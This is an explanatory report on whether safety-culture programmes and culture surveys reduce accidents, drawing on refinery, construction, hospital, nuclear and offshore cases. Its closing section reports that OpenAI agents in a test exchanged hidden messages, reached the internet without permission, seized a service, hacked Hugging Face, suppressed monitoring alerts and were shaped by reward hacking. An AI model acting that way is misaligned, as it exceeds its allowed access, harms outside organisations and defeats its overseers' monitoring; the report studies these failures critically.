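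### At a refinery and on building sites

Zohar and Luria used a similar method at three companies, one of them an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. For three months, supervisors and their managers received feedback every two weeks on how often supervisors talked about safety. In the refining section, the share of conversations involving safety rose from about 35 per cent to 50 per cent, and then to about 70 per cent during the four months after the feedback stopped. In the canning and distribution section, it rose from 25 per cent to 40 per cent, and then to about 65 per cent.

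Workers also behaved more safely. In the refining section, observers checked whether workers grounded electrical equipment and used tools that don't make sparks. Both precautions help prevent fires and explosions, so this study comes a little closer to measuring process safety than most.

The continued rise does not fit the expectation that gains fade once a campaign ends, although four months is a short time. Zohar and Luria attribute it to a change in policy. Senior managers regularly received figures showing that workers behaved more safely when supervisors talked about safety, and that output had not suffered. The researchers had also said from the start that the new way of supervising would become normal practice after the study. If Zohar and Luria are right, the gains lasted because senior managers changed what they expected of supervisors, which is partly a structural change. But the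 researchers compared each section only with its own earlier record, so another change at the refinery could have contributed.

A Danish team led by Pete Kines applied the method in the construction industry. *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*, a summary from the European Union's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes the team's study of seven foremen at four sites. Four foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, and the other three served as a comparison. The team kept measuring for 16 weeks after the coaching ended.

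At first, workers recalled safety coming up in only 6 to 16 per cent of their conversations with foremen. This share rose more than fourfold in the two coached groups. The team also inspected the sites and recorded whether conditions and behaviour met safety requirements. Compliance rose by 7 per cent in one coached group and 12 per cent in the other, while the three comparison groups showed no significant trend. The largest gains were in railings and in covers over openings, so talking about safety apparently led crews to put up better physical protection.

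Safety climate hardly changed, rising in only one of the two groups and on only one of the seven dimensions the team measured. That is a problem for Zohar's explanation that workers act more safely because they come to see safety as a higher priority. Perhaps a foreman who mentions a missing railing gets it fixed regardless of what the crew thinks about safety in general.

The Danish study is also small. The team made 22,077 safety observations but compared only five groups of workers. Even if the coaching did nothing, two groups picked at random from the five would have a one in ten chance of being the two that improved the most. Five groups are too few to support EU-OSHA's claim that better communication "will always improve safety at any given workplace", and EU-OSHA itself acknowledges that nobody tested whether the method works on other sites.

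These studies are also not fully independent of one another. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) lists eight earlier studies that tested a programme's effect on safety climate and related outcomes. Zohar wrote or co-wrote four of them, including the Danish one. Other researchers have also had favourable results. Bronkhorst and colleagues ran a field experiment in health care with activities at several levels of the organisation, and both climate and safety behaviour improved. Schwatka (2019) describes a trial by Jane Mullen and Kevin Kelloway in which Canadian health-care managers took a one-day course. Compared with a control group, the managers became more confident about promoting safety and expressed stronger intentions to do so, and their employees noticed better leadership.

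Intentions and confidence are weak evidence about injuries, though. Of the supervisor studies described here, only Zohar's first trial reports fewer injuries, and those were minor.

### Hospitals with and without a safety programme

Changing a whole hospital is harder than influencing a team's supervisor. The Health Foundation, a British charity, attempted it with the Safer Patients Initiative, which combined more reliable routines for particular kinds of care with an effort to change how the whole organisation treated safety.

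The first phase lasted 18 months and involved four hospitals, one in each country of the United Kingdom. Researchers compared them with 18 other hospitals. Senior staff knew the programme well and were enthusiastic about it. *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (2011) reports that staff became better at monitoring patients' vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, and that one measure of how staff perceived their organisation improved. The programme had no additional effect on the other problems it targeted.

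The second benefit was tiny, at 0.08 points on a five-point scale. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* notes that it was the only one of 11 changes in the staff survey that favoured the programme's hospitals. The difference was significant at the 1 per cent level, but if 11 independent measures differed only by chance, at least one would reach that level about one time in ten.

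Deaths were not a sensitive enough measure to detect an effect. Reviewers read the case notes of 178 patients who had died and judged that poor care had contributed to four of the deaths. Preventing all four would have reduced deaths by only about 2 per cent, too little to distinguish from normal variation in hospital mortality.

For the second phase, *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine hospitals in the programme with nine similar ones outside it. According to the Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), staff at the programme hospitals became markedly better at monitoring vital signs and scoring patients' risk. Staff at the comparison hospitals improved by about as much. Only one dimension of the staff survey changed significantly, and this time the change favoured the comparison hospitals.

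Neither benefit from the first phase appeared again. Without the comparison hospitals, the charity would have seen impressive before-and-after figures and could reasonably have concluded that its programme had produced them.

The programme's methods may still have been useful. Other hospitals may have adopted similar methods on their own during the same years, so the methods could have worked everywhere while the programme added nothing. The Health Foundation also points out that many aspects of care were already good at the start, leaving little room for improvement. But the initiative didn't make its hospitals measurably safer than the comparison hospitals, even though it had money, outside expertise and committed leaders. A company that promises to change its culture after an accident usually offers much the same things.

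*Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* reports a smaller but randomised trial on 33 wards in five British hospitals. On the wards assigned to the programme, patients answered questions about safety and reported their concerns, and staff met to plan responses. No ward dropped out, and 86 per cent of patients took part. At 6 and 12 months, the programme had no significant effect on any outcome, including harm to patients.

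The wards that followed the programme most closely improved the most. The programme may work when staff take it seriously, but self-selection could also explain this result, because wards weren't randomly assigned to take it seriously.

Other trials look more successful partly because of what they count. *Effectiveness of an educational intervention to improve the safety culture*, a randomised trial with trainee family doctors and their tutors, measured culture by the number of safety events doctors reported, and concluded that the teaching worked. More reporting is useful if somebody acts on the reports, but by itself it doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm.

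### Catheter infections in intensive care

The most impressive results in hospitals concern a single, well-understood danger, bloodstream infection from central venous catheters. Patients in intensive care often have one of these tubes, which run into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In 2004, 103 intensive-care units at 67 hospitals in Michigan began a programme to prevent these infections. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that their infection rate fell by 66 per cent.

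England tried to reproduce this between 2009 and 2011 with Matching Michigan, a project that combined technical measures with efforts to change staff behaviour. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections fell by 60 per cent in adult units, but that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, even if just as many of its patients are infected.

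Infections may have been falling regardless of Matching Michigan. *Generalisability and Cost-Impact of Antibiotic-Impregnated Central Venous Catheters* covers 16 children's intensive-care units in England, where bloodstream infections among patients with standard catheters fell steadily from 2003 to 2012. This decline began six years before Matching Michigan. Children's units differ from adult ones, but doctors and nurses in both had access to the same research and faced similar pressure to control infections.

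Suppose, for illustration, that infections in adult units were already falling by 15 per cent a year. Without the project, 100 infections would have fallen to 72 after two years. The actual fall of 60 per cent leaves 40, so the project could account for the drop from 72 to 40, or about 45 per cent. The earlier trend would explain the whole improvement only if infections had been falling by 37 per cent a year.

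Dutch hospitals could choose whether to monitor catheter-related bloodstream infections, and a national safety programme that began in 2009 encouraged more of them to do so. *Catheter-related bloodstream surveillance and a patient safety program* (van der Kooi, Smid and colleagues, 2019) found that the risk of infection was about 60 per cent lower in 2010 than in 2009. But only nine hospitals took part in 2009, compared with 43 in 2014. Each year's national figure therefore covers a different set of hospitals, and nobody had recorded infections at the later ones before they joined.

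Spanish evidence suggests that the general trend is not the whole explanation. Hospitals in one region took part in several programmes, including a national one for intensive care. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that between 2007 and 2019, catheter infections fell notably in these hospitals' intensive-care units, but infections from some kinds of catheter rose on their ordinary wards. A general improvement in the hospitals should have reduced infections on the wards too. The comparison is rough because ward patients usually have different catheters, but it suggests that the improvement was limited to the places where staff had worked on it, and did not spread through the hospital as a change in general culture might have.

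These projects probably prevented many infections, though fewer than the headline figures imply. They are poor evidence for culture change itself, because they changed how staff handled catheters while also trying to change attitudes, and nobody can separate the two effects. They also had an advantage over the Safer Patients Initiative, because staff knew which harm they were trying to prevent and could count it every month.

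### Persuasion compared with engineering and enforcement

Most trials compare a programme with doing nothing. A company that has just had an accident also needs to know whether spending the same money on something else would work better. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies of 120 programmes, drawn from searches up to July 2015. Only 16 of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a programme without random assignment, and 54 followed injuries or a similar measure over time.

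| Approach | What the review concludes |
|---|---|
| Information and persuasive campaigns | Too little evidence to judge |
| Safety training, general coaching and feedback | Less effective, and training is ineffective without other measures |
| Safety climate programmes, such as leadership training | Modest effects over short periods |
| Intensive group discussions | Possibly a strong effect over the medium term, on limited evidence |
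| Laws and regulations | Help to prevent accidents, with smaller effects |
| Enforcement | Small effects, but more consistent |
| Engineering changes | More effective than the other approaches |
| Several measures at once across an organisation | Moderate to strong effects, especially with engineering changes |

Engineering changes worked best when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. A fixed guard over a saw blade, for example, protects even a tired or careless worker. Persuasion, such as getting workers to wear gloves, has to work on every worker again each shift.

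Programmes also tended to do better when they addressed a particular hazard whose causes researchers understood than when they tried to prevent every kind of injury at once, for instance through general safety training. This matches the contrast between the catheter projects and the Safer Patients Initiative, and Leveson gives a similar explanation for why the Navy keeps SUBSAFE so narrow.

The ranking is uncertain, partly because few of the studies compared two approaches in the same workplace. Engineers may also have intervened where a simple fix was available and left the harder problems to trainers and managers. Dyreborg and colleagues rated only about a third of the studies as high quality and could not assess whether unsuccessful programmes had gone unpublished. Several of the supervisor trials are in the modest category. The reviewers had no obvious reason to be hard on these trials,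 since Johnny Dyreborg and Pete Kines both worked on the Danish one.

Even a small effect from enforcement can prevent many injuries when inspectors cover a whole country, which is why the reviewers recommend it to governments. The same effect might be hard to see inside a single company. Enforcement could have a larger effect on a company that has broken its promises, but the average across all workplaces can't show whether it does.

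Poor study design has made some older approaches look more effective than the evidence warrants. Behaviour-based safety programmes, in which colleagues observe one another and give feedback on safe and unsafe acts, have been popular in industry for decades. Tuncel and colleagues combined 13 studies of them in 2006, and injuries fell in every one. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British institute that appraises research reviews, found the underlying studies to be of poor quality. Twelve had no comparison group, and Tuncel and colleagues left the other study's comparison group out of their calculation. Regression to the mean could therefore explain some of the falls, and studies of unsuccessful programmes may have gone unpublished.

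### What the trials have not reached

More recent reviews have found little evidence to fill the gaps. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) covers 53 reviews published since 2015, which researchers at RAND Europe collected. Twelve dealt with education and training but only three with safety culture and attitudes. The studies behind the reviews were often poor and lacked objective measures of safety. Some tested whether workers knew more about safety after a programme, but not whether they had fewer injuries.

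After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to monitor safety culture both within the agency and at the companies it regulates, so its inspectors need better evidence on what to recommend when they find a problem. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026), in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, searched for programmes that improve each of ten traits of a good safety culture. They found programmes for eight of the traits, but none for a questioning attitude or sound decision-making.

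Investigators most often blame disasters on a lack of those two traits, which was central to the failures at NASA and TEPCO. The FAA's researchers found no tested way to teach the traits, though they could have missed a study because they relied on expert suggestions and a targeted search.

The most striking success that Beckel and colleagues report is from the railways. In a programme sponsored by the federal railway regulator, workers gave one another feedback on unsafe acts, managers had leadership training, and the railway analysed and fixed the safety problems that workers found. Risky behaviour fell by 80 per cent, and derailments and other incidents by 81 per cent. This result is unusually relevant because a derailment can be a large accident, but fixing the problems may have prevented more derailments than the feedback or the training did. Beckel and colleagues also judge success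 generously. They write that NASA's safety-culture programme "offers hope" because it has reached its 16th year, although a programme can last a long time without making anything safer.

Nobody is likely to run a trial that measures major accidents directly, because it would have to be very large. If a programme prevents a quarter of injuries at sites that average four a year, and injuries occur independently, researchers need about 55 sites in each group, observed for one year, to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Among members of Responsible Care, chemical plants had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year. Researchers would need about 1,400 plants in each group for ten years to have the same chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate.

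The trials are also too short to test the theory of drift. The Danish team stopped measuring 16 weeks after the coaching ended, and the trial with patient feedback lasted a year. The drift Rasmussen described can take years, as it did at the drug companies that Haunschild and her colleagues studied. A programme could succeed in every trial described here and still lose its effect before it was needed.

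The supervisor trials also treated teams within a company differently but kept the same senior leaders over all of them, so they can't show what happens when a chief executive makes a sincere commitment or abandons one. Zohar and Polachek recognised this limitation and wanted to extend their feedback to senior managers, whose priorities they expected to spread down through the company.

Finally, these researchers mostly worked with organisations that had agreed to an experiment in ordinary times. After a disaster, the same programme could achieve more, because staff may pay closer attention and there may be more to fix than at the English hospitals. It could achieve less if managers adopt it mainly to satisfy a court or regulator. In the trial at the metalworking company, supervisors made room for safety by putting less emphasis on speed. A company trying to recover lost production after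 an accident will find that harder to accept than a training course.

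## Whether culture surveys predict failures

Companies that have promised to change their culture usually offer a survey as proof. The consultants NASA hired after Columbia measured their progress with their own questionnaire, and several of the controlled trials relied partly on questionnaires. A better score is reassuring only if workplaces with better scores later have fewer failures, and if raising the score lowers the risk. Researchers know much more about the first condition than the second.

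### How a survey produces a score

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe a 2010 survey of 63 nuclear power sites, 97 per cent of those in the United States. They began with 110 statements and discarded those that many people skipped, that repeated one another or that seemed unrelated to the rest. This left 60 statements in nine groups, including management commitment, training and willingness to raise concerns.

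Staff rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" and "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Another statement was about whether they felt able to report their own mistakes to their supervisor. Each site's score was the average of the answers from about 46 people. The researchers also checked that people at the same site tended to agree, since a shared culture should produce similar answers.

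The average score was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established what score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, so a company can compare its score only with other companies' scores or its own past scores.

Statements about personal responsibility are also nearly useless, because almost everyone believes that they take safety seriously. Answers to them averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with how well a plant ran.

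### Climate and injuries

Most research compares climate scores with everyday injuries. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Michael Christian and colleagues, which combined earlier studies and found that organisations with better climates tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with an average correlation of –0.39. Because of results like this, *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls climate a "robust predictor" of safety.

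Many of the underlying studies compared survey results with injuries that had already happened. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated these from studies that counted injuries after the survey.

| What the studies compared | Results averaged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A group's climate and its later injuries | 11 | –0.24 |
| A group's injuries and its later climate | 10 | –0.29 |
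| A person's injuries and that person's later view of the climate | 32 | –0.16 |

A correlation of –0.24 means that if 100 workplaces were ranked by climate and again by later injuries, about 29 of the 50 with better climates would be in the half with fewer injuries. If climate scores were unrelated to injuries, 25 would be. An insurer with thousands of customers could use that difference, but a manager could learn very little from it about one factory.

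Injuries predicted climate (–0.29) at least as well as climate predicted injuries (–0.24). Beus and colleagues consider the difference very small and think each influences the other. When someone on a crew gets hurt, the others may reconsider how much their managers care about safety. A poor climate score may therefore be partly a result of earlier injuries.

The link between survey scores and later injuries also varied a great deal between studies, and in some settings there may be none. It was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Those periods averaged only about nine months, while a company that promises lasting change after a disaster needs to know about the next ten or twenty years.

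Unreported injuries make all these figures less certain. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that American workers may not report up to two-thirds of their injuries and illnesses, for fear of punishment or of losing a bonus. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the link between climate and injuries is stronger than measured.

### What companies advertise and what their staff see

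Employees' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries more reliably than any other part of a climate survey. Its correlation with injuries was –0.30, and it was the only part for which Beus and colleagues found a link that held across settings. It measures what employees believe about their managers, which may be quite different from what the managers announce.

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the values that large American companies advertised on their websites with what employees believed about their managers. They found no relationship between the advertised values, such as integrity, and how well the companies performed. Companies did perform better where employees said that managers were honest and that their actions matched their words.

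This is useful evidence about declarations, which cost almost nothing to publish, but the three economists measured financial performance, not accidents. Employees may also think better of their managers when the company is making money, just as crews think better of theirs when nobody has been hurt.

### Nuclear plants one year later

The nuclear survey is more relevant to large accidents, because Morrow and colleagues compared its scores with how well the plants ran. They used 11 measures for 2010, the year of the survey, and again for 2011. These are the correlations for six of them:

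| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | –0.37* | –0.27* |
| Impurities in the plant's water and steam systems | –0.27* | –0.45* |
| Complaints by staff to the federal regulator | –0.21 | –0.36* |
| Extra oversight ordered by the regulator | –0.23 | –0.30* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | –0.36* | –0.22 |
| Injuries that kept people off work or on restricted duties, and deaths | 0.01 | –0.25 |

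*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Across both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Plants with better scores therefore ran somewhat better. The score had no significant link with injuries in either year, although the 2011 correlation was close to significant. This is another reason not to judge process safety by injury rates, as BP mistakenly did.

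Morrow and colleagues surveyed each plant only once, and they say their study doesn't show that improving a plant's culture would improve its operation. A plant with old equipment might have frequent shutdowns in both years, and its staff, knowing about the shutdowns, might rate its culture lower. The survey would then appear to predict problems that the staff had already seen.

*Nuclear industry safety culture* (Miller, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) cites the nuclear study and the two reviews as evidence that safety performance improves as culture improves. But all three mainly compare workplaces with different scores, rather than tracking whether safety improves when a workplace's score rises.

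Research that follows workplaces over time is less encouraging. In a five-year study described by Morrow and colleagues, Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin found that a better safety climate led to greater motivation and then to safer behaviour, which was followed by fewer accidents. But climate itself did not predict the next year's accidents. Kathryn Mearns and colleagues studied offshore oil and gas installations, but part of their analysis included only 13. The correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and they were weaker in the second year.

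A US Department of Energy contractor ran the same survey in 2017 and 2020. EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide* (2023) reports that scores on several groups of questions rose significantly between the two surveys, and that survey results correlated with some of the contractor's performance data. But without a similar contractor for comparison, nobody can tell whether the change in culture or something else improved performance.

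Even if survey results were reliably linked to shutdowns, that would not show that they predict disasters. At Davis-Besse, the regulator's indicators looked good while acid was eating through the reactor lid. A survey that perfectly predicted those indicators could still have missed the danger there.

### The favourable survey on Snorre A

In November 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well beneath its Snorre A platform. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how gas surrounded the platform but did not catch fire. Helicopters evacuated most of the staff, and about 35 people stayed. They broke several safety rules while restoring the main power, and eventually stopped the flow by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well.

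Researchers surveyed the safety culture on a Statoil platform the year before a blowout there, with favourable results. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared that survey with two investigations of the blowout, which found poor planning, inadequate risk assessment and a failure to follow Statoil's own requirements. The survey and the investigations gave very different accounts of the same organisation, and Antonsen came to doubt that such surveys can identify organisations prone to major accidents.

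The survey may still have described the crew accurately. Wackers and Coeckelbergh say the imagination of the people who stayed on the platform saved it, which is consistent with a crew whose members trusted one another and knew their work. They trace the blowout to Statoil's efforts to improve business performance, which had come to govern safety-critical work. A questionnaire about colleagues and supervisors could easily miss that pressure even if it described the crew accurately.

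The investigators also had hindsight, so their findings are an imperfect standard for judging the survey. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that when Norwegian petroleum investigators blame a "poor" safety culture, they may stop looking for causes too soon. If Antonsen had compared surveys and investigations on several platforms, including some without a blowout, he could have shown how often a good score is misleading.

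More specific questions may work better. In 2010 Norway's petroleum regulator asked 231 platform managers, technical staff and workers' representatives how they assessed risk. *Survey reveals offshore risk* (NewsInEnglish.no, 2010) reports that some admitted operations had started without measures to reduce the danger. People can more easily give a vague, agreeable answer about whether safety comes first than about a particular operation.

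### The Deepwater Horizon survey

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, commissioned a study of its safety culture in November 2009, according to a statement by the surveying firm Lloyd's Register in Energy Voice. About a month before the explosion, the firm's team spent several days on the rig, where it gave Transocean's crew a questionnaire and held group discussions.

Some of the answers were good. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) reports that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the problem could be fixed on the rig. The presidential commission on the spill later noted that the surveyors had judged the rig relatively strong on many core aspects of safety management.

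Other answers were worrying. Only 46.3 per cent of workers felt they could report a risky mistake of their own without fear of reprisal (Chernoff, *Study*, 2010). Workers particularly feared reporting dropped objects. They also said they often saw unsafe behaviour. Some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (Harper's, 2010).

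This survey therefore found more than the one on Snorre A. It revealed fear and neglected maintenance, but not what went wrong on April 20, when workers misread a pressure test on a badly sealed well. People can't report a danger they don't recognise, and the surveyors thought that crews might wrongly believe they understood every hazard. They had also questioned Transocean's staff, whereas BP had designed the well.

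Fear of reprisal also did not distinguish the Deepwater Horizon from Transocean's other rigs. British inspectors visited four of the company's North Sea rigs the year before the disaster and criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", although they praised the company's training. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reported their leaked findings. None of those four rigs had a comparable disaster.

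Even a much better survey would have this difficulty, because disasters are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 rigs will have a major accident next year, and each of the 250 rigs with the worst survey scores is three times as likely to have one as each of the others.

| | Rigs | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Worst scores | 250 | 2.5 |
| Better scores | 750 | 2.5 |

A regulator who inspected only the 250 rigs with the worst scores would be using inspectors' time well, since the risk of an accident is three times as high on those rigs as on the others. But about 99 per cent of them would have had no accident even without an inspection, and half of the accidents would happen on rigs with better scores. A single survey before a disaster, whether favourable or worrying, therefore doesn't prove whether surveys work.

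### How a score can rise while the risk stays the same

A company that surveys its staff just after an accident will probably get a low score, because injuries affect how people see the safety climate. If the next two years are quiet, the score may recover whether or not managers changed anything, through the same regression to the mean that affects injury counts.

The average score can also change when different people answer. In the nuclear survey, 48 per cent of the people invited responded. Suppose a site has 60 contented employees who give an average rating of 6 and 40 discontented ones who give 4. If everyone answers, the score is 5.2. If half of the discontented employees ignore the next survey because the last one changed nothing, the score rises to 5.5, although nobody has changed their mind.

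Managers have a reason to influence survey answers when something valuable depends on them. In 2009 Norway's rail regulator gave the body that runs the national railway infrastructure a three-year safety authorisation on condition that it improve its safety management, including its culture. The organisation hired an outside assessor, Det Norske Veritas, to assess its culture and to do so again about a year and a half later (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). Using an outside assessor makes crude manipulation harder, but staff can usually guess what their employer needs them to say, and a manager can remind them of the company's safety slogans the week before the assessment.

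Employees who are afraid to report a mistake may also be afraid to criticise their managers in a survey, especially if their team is small enough for someone to identify them. A successful effort to make people speak up could then lower the score, because staff feel free to complain for the first time. A company that punished managers for falling scores would discourage this honesty.

Workers may take "safety" in a survey question to mean only avoiding personal injuries. Even after the explosion, a Transocean spokesperson pointed to the rig's seven-year injury record, according to Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*. Workers who constantly hear about dropped tools and handrails may rate their employer highly on safety without thinking about the well. The nuclear survey partly avoided this problem because its questions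 referred to "nuclear safety". A refinery's survey could include separate questions about leaks, alarms and overdue inspections.

### Checking what people do

Borys recommends using climate surveys to judge whether safety programmes work. That is reasonable for programmes aimed at everyday injuries, if the company also has a comparison group. To judge a promise made after a disaster, the company needs other evidence as well. Key and colleagues list interviews, focus groups, observation, reporting programmes and reviews of past incidents as ways to assess a culture.

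Records of stopped work are among the most direct evidence of a safety culture. An auditor can ask for every job that someone halted on safety grounds in the past year, how much the delay cost and what happened to the person who halted it. NASA's managers said after Columbia that any employee could stop work, and such a list would have tested that claim better than asking employees whether they agreed. If the list is empty, there may have been nothing to stop, so the auditor would have to look for jobs that someone should have stopped, such as those that went ahead with an alarm out of service.

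Employees' reports of problems are also informative, but their meaning depends on whether they are made internally or to a regulator. Stubben and Welch found that companies whose employees used internal channels more had fewer lawsuits later. At the nuclear plants, however, sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the federal regulator in the following year, with a correlation of –0.48. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they no longer trust their own plant to act. A rise in internal reports alongside a fall in complaints to the regulator would therefore be a better sign than either change alone, provided that managers haven't frightened people away from the regulator.

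Interviews by outsiders take longer than surveys and depend on the interviewer's judgement, but the interviewer can ask for examples. The expert panel on Boeing, for instance, found that many employees did not understand how the new safety system applied to them. A questionnaire that asked only whether Boeing had such a system would have produced a favourable answer.

Nobody has shown that any of these checks predicts major accidents, because there are too few accidents to test them against. Managers can also game them, for instance by encouraging crews to halt trivial jobs. But an auditor can check whether a stopped job was trivial much more easily than whether a survey score of 6 out of 7 is accurate.

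## What AI developers have promised and what followed

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three have promised reforms after public failures, but their records are short. OpenAI made its most important promises in August and September 2026, so by late November there were only about three months of conduct to judge them by.

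Many of these failures involved agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers test agents in closed environments, sometimes with safeguards turned off to see what the underlying model can do. An agent that escapes the test environment can damage other organisations' computers before anyone notices.

### OpenAI's safety committee

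Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems follow human intentions. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He urged his remaining colleagues to bring about "the cultural change that's needed". On the day he explained his departure, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved his team.

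OpenAI responded with a structural change in May 2024, when its board set up a Safety and Security Committee. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns.

That power applied to releases, but OpenAI's most serious security failure happened during internal tests, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. BP's refinery reforms had a similar gap because they didn't cover drilling. The committee did oversee OpenAI's review of the failure, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

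### Warnings in May and June 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to break in. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the dates when its staff came across the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
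|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were exchanging messages, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5–6 | After a software service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and tightened the controls |
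| July 7 | The tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and found a new way to exchange messages |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to connect their own agents with the attack and stop the test |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. About ten days after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

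The responders on June 27 knew that agents were exchanging messages. But OpenAI admits that during the July repair, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the messages existed or how much they mattered.

The July repair held for about two days. The July 8 failure was new under the narrow definition of recurrence, because the agents exploited a different flaw. It was a repeat under the broad definition, because staff had fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for others.

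This looks a little like the start of normalisation of deviance, since staff twice saw agents exceed their limits and let the work continue. But two occasions in about a month are weak evidence, as OpenAI runs a great many tests and most odd alerts may turn out to be harmless. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

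OpenAI also found that one cause was that some training runs rewarded agents even when they got the answer by unintended means, which made them more likely to do it again. This has little to do with employees' attitudes, and better attitudes would help only if someone then checked the rewards and corrected them.

### What the first outside review left out

OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack, and they published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. By July 7 staff had already seen the agents' conduct in May, let the June test continue and finished the July repair, so the reviewers could not study why people had let the agents carry on.

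The three researchers also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons. The company says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. The organisational causes of the Hugging Face attack have therefore had much less outside scrutiny than those of the Columbia accident or the Texas City explosion, where investigators spent months examining how managers made decisions.

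### The 30-minute rule

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said the response to the attack had to include "changing our culture". The measures the company announced on August 18 were mostly technical and procedural. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes closer monitoring of models, more isolated test environments and stricter security standards for training. OpenAI had previously monitored only what it considered its riskiest work.

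One of the new procedures directly addresses what went wrong in June. Automated tools must alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test.

On June 27, staff investigated a genuine alert, found which test had caused it and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, finding the source would not be enough, because whoever wants to continue has the burden of proof. Before both shuttle losses, by contrast, NASA's engineers had to show that flying was unsafe. OpenAI's rule is a structural change because it determines when work stops, whatever the person on call believes about safety.

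The rule still depends on people's judgement of what counts as a false alarm. An engineer who has dismissed dozens of harmless alerts in a week may dismiss the next one too quickly. An auditor could check for this by asking for a list of alerts that shows the decision on each and how long it took.

The rule also depends on the alert reaching staff, since the 30 minutes don't start until it does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

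OpenAI said that the new measures would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Every run needs this extra computing, whether or not anything goes wrong. In Rasmussen's theory, recurring burdens like this gradually push people back towards the safety limit, so a check in 2028 would be a better test of the promise than one in 2026.

### A pause that OpenAI had promised in advance

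OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, stayed on hold for longer. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

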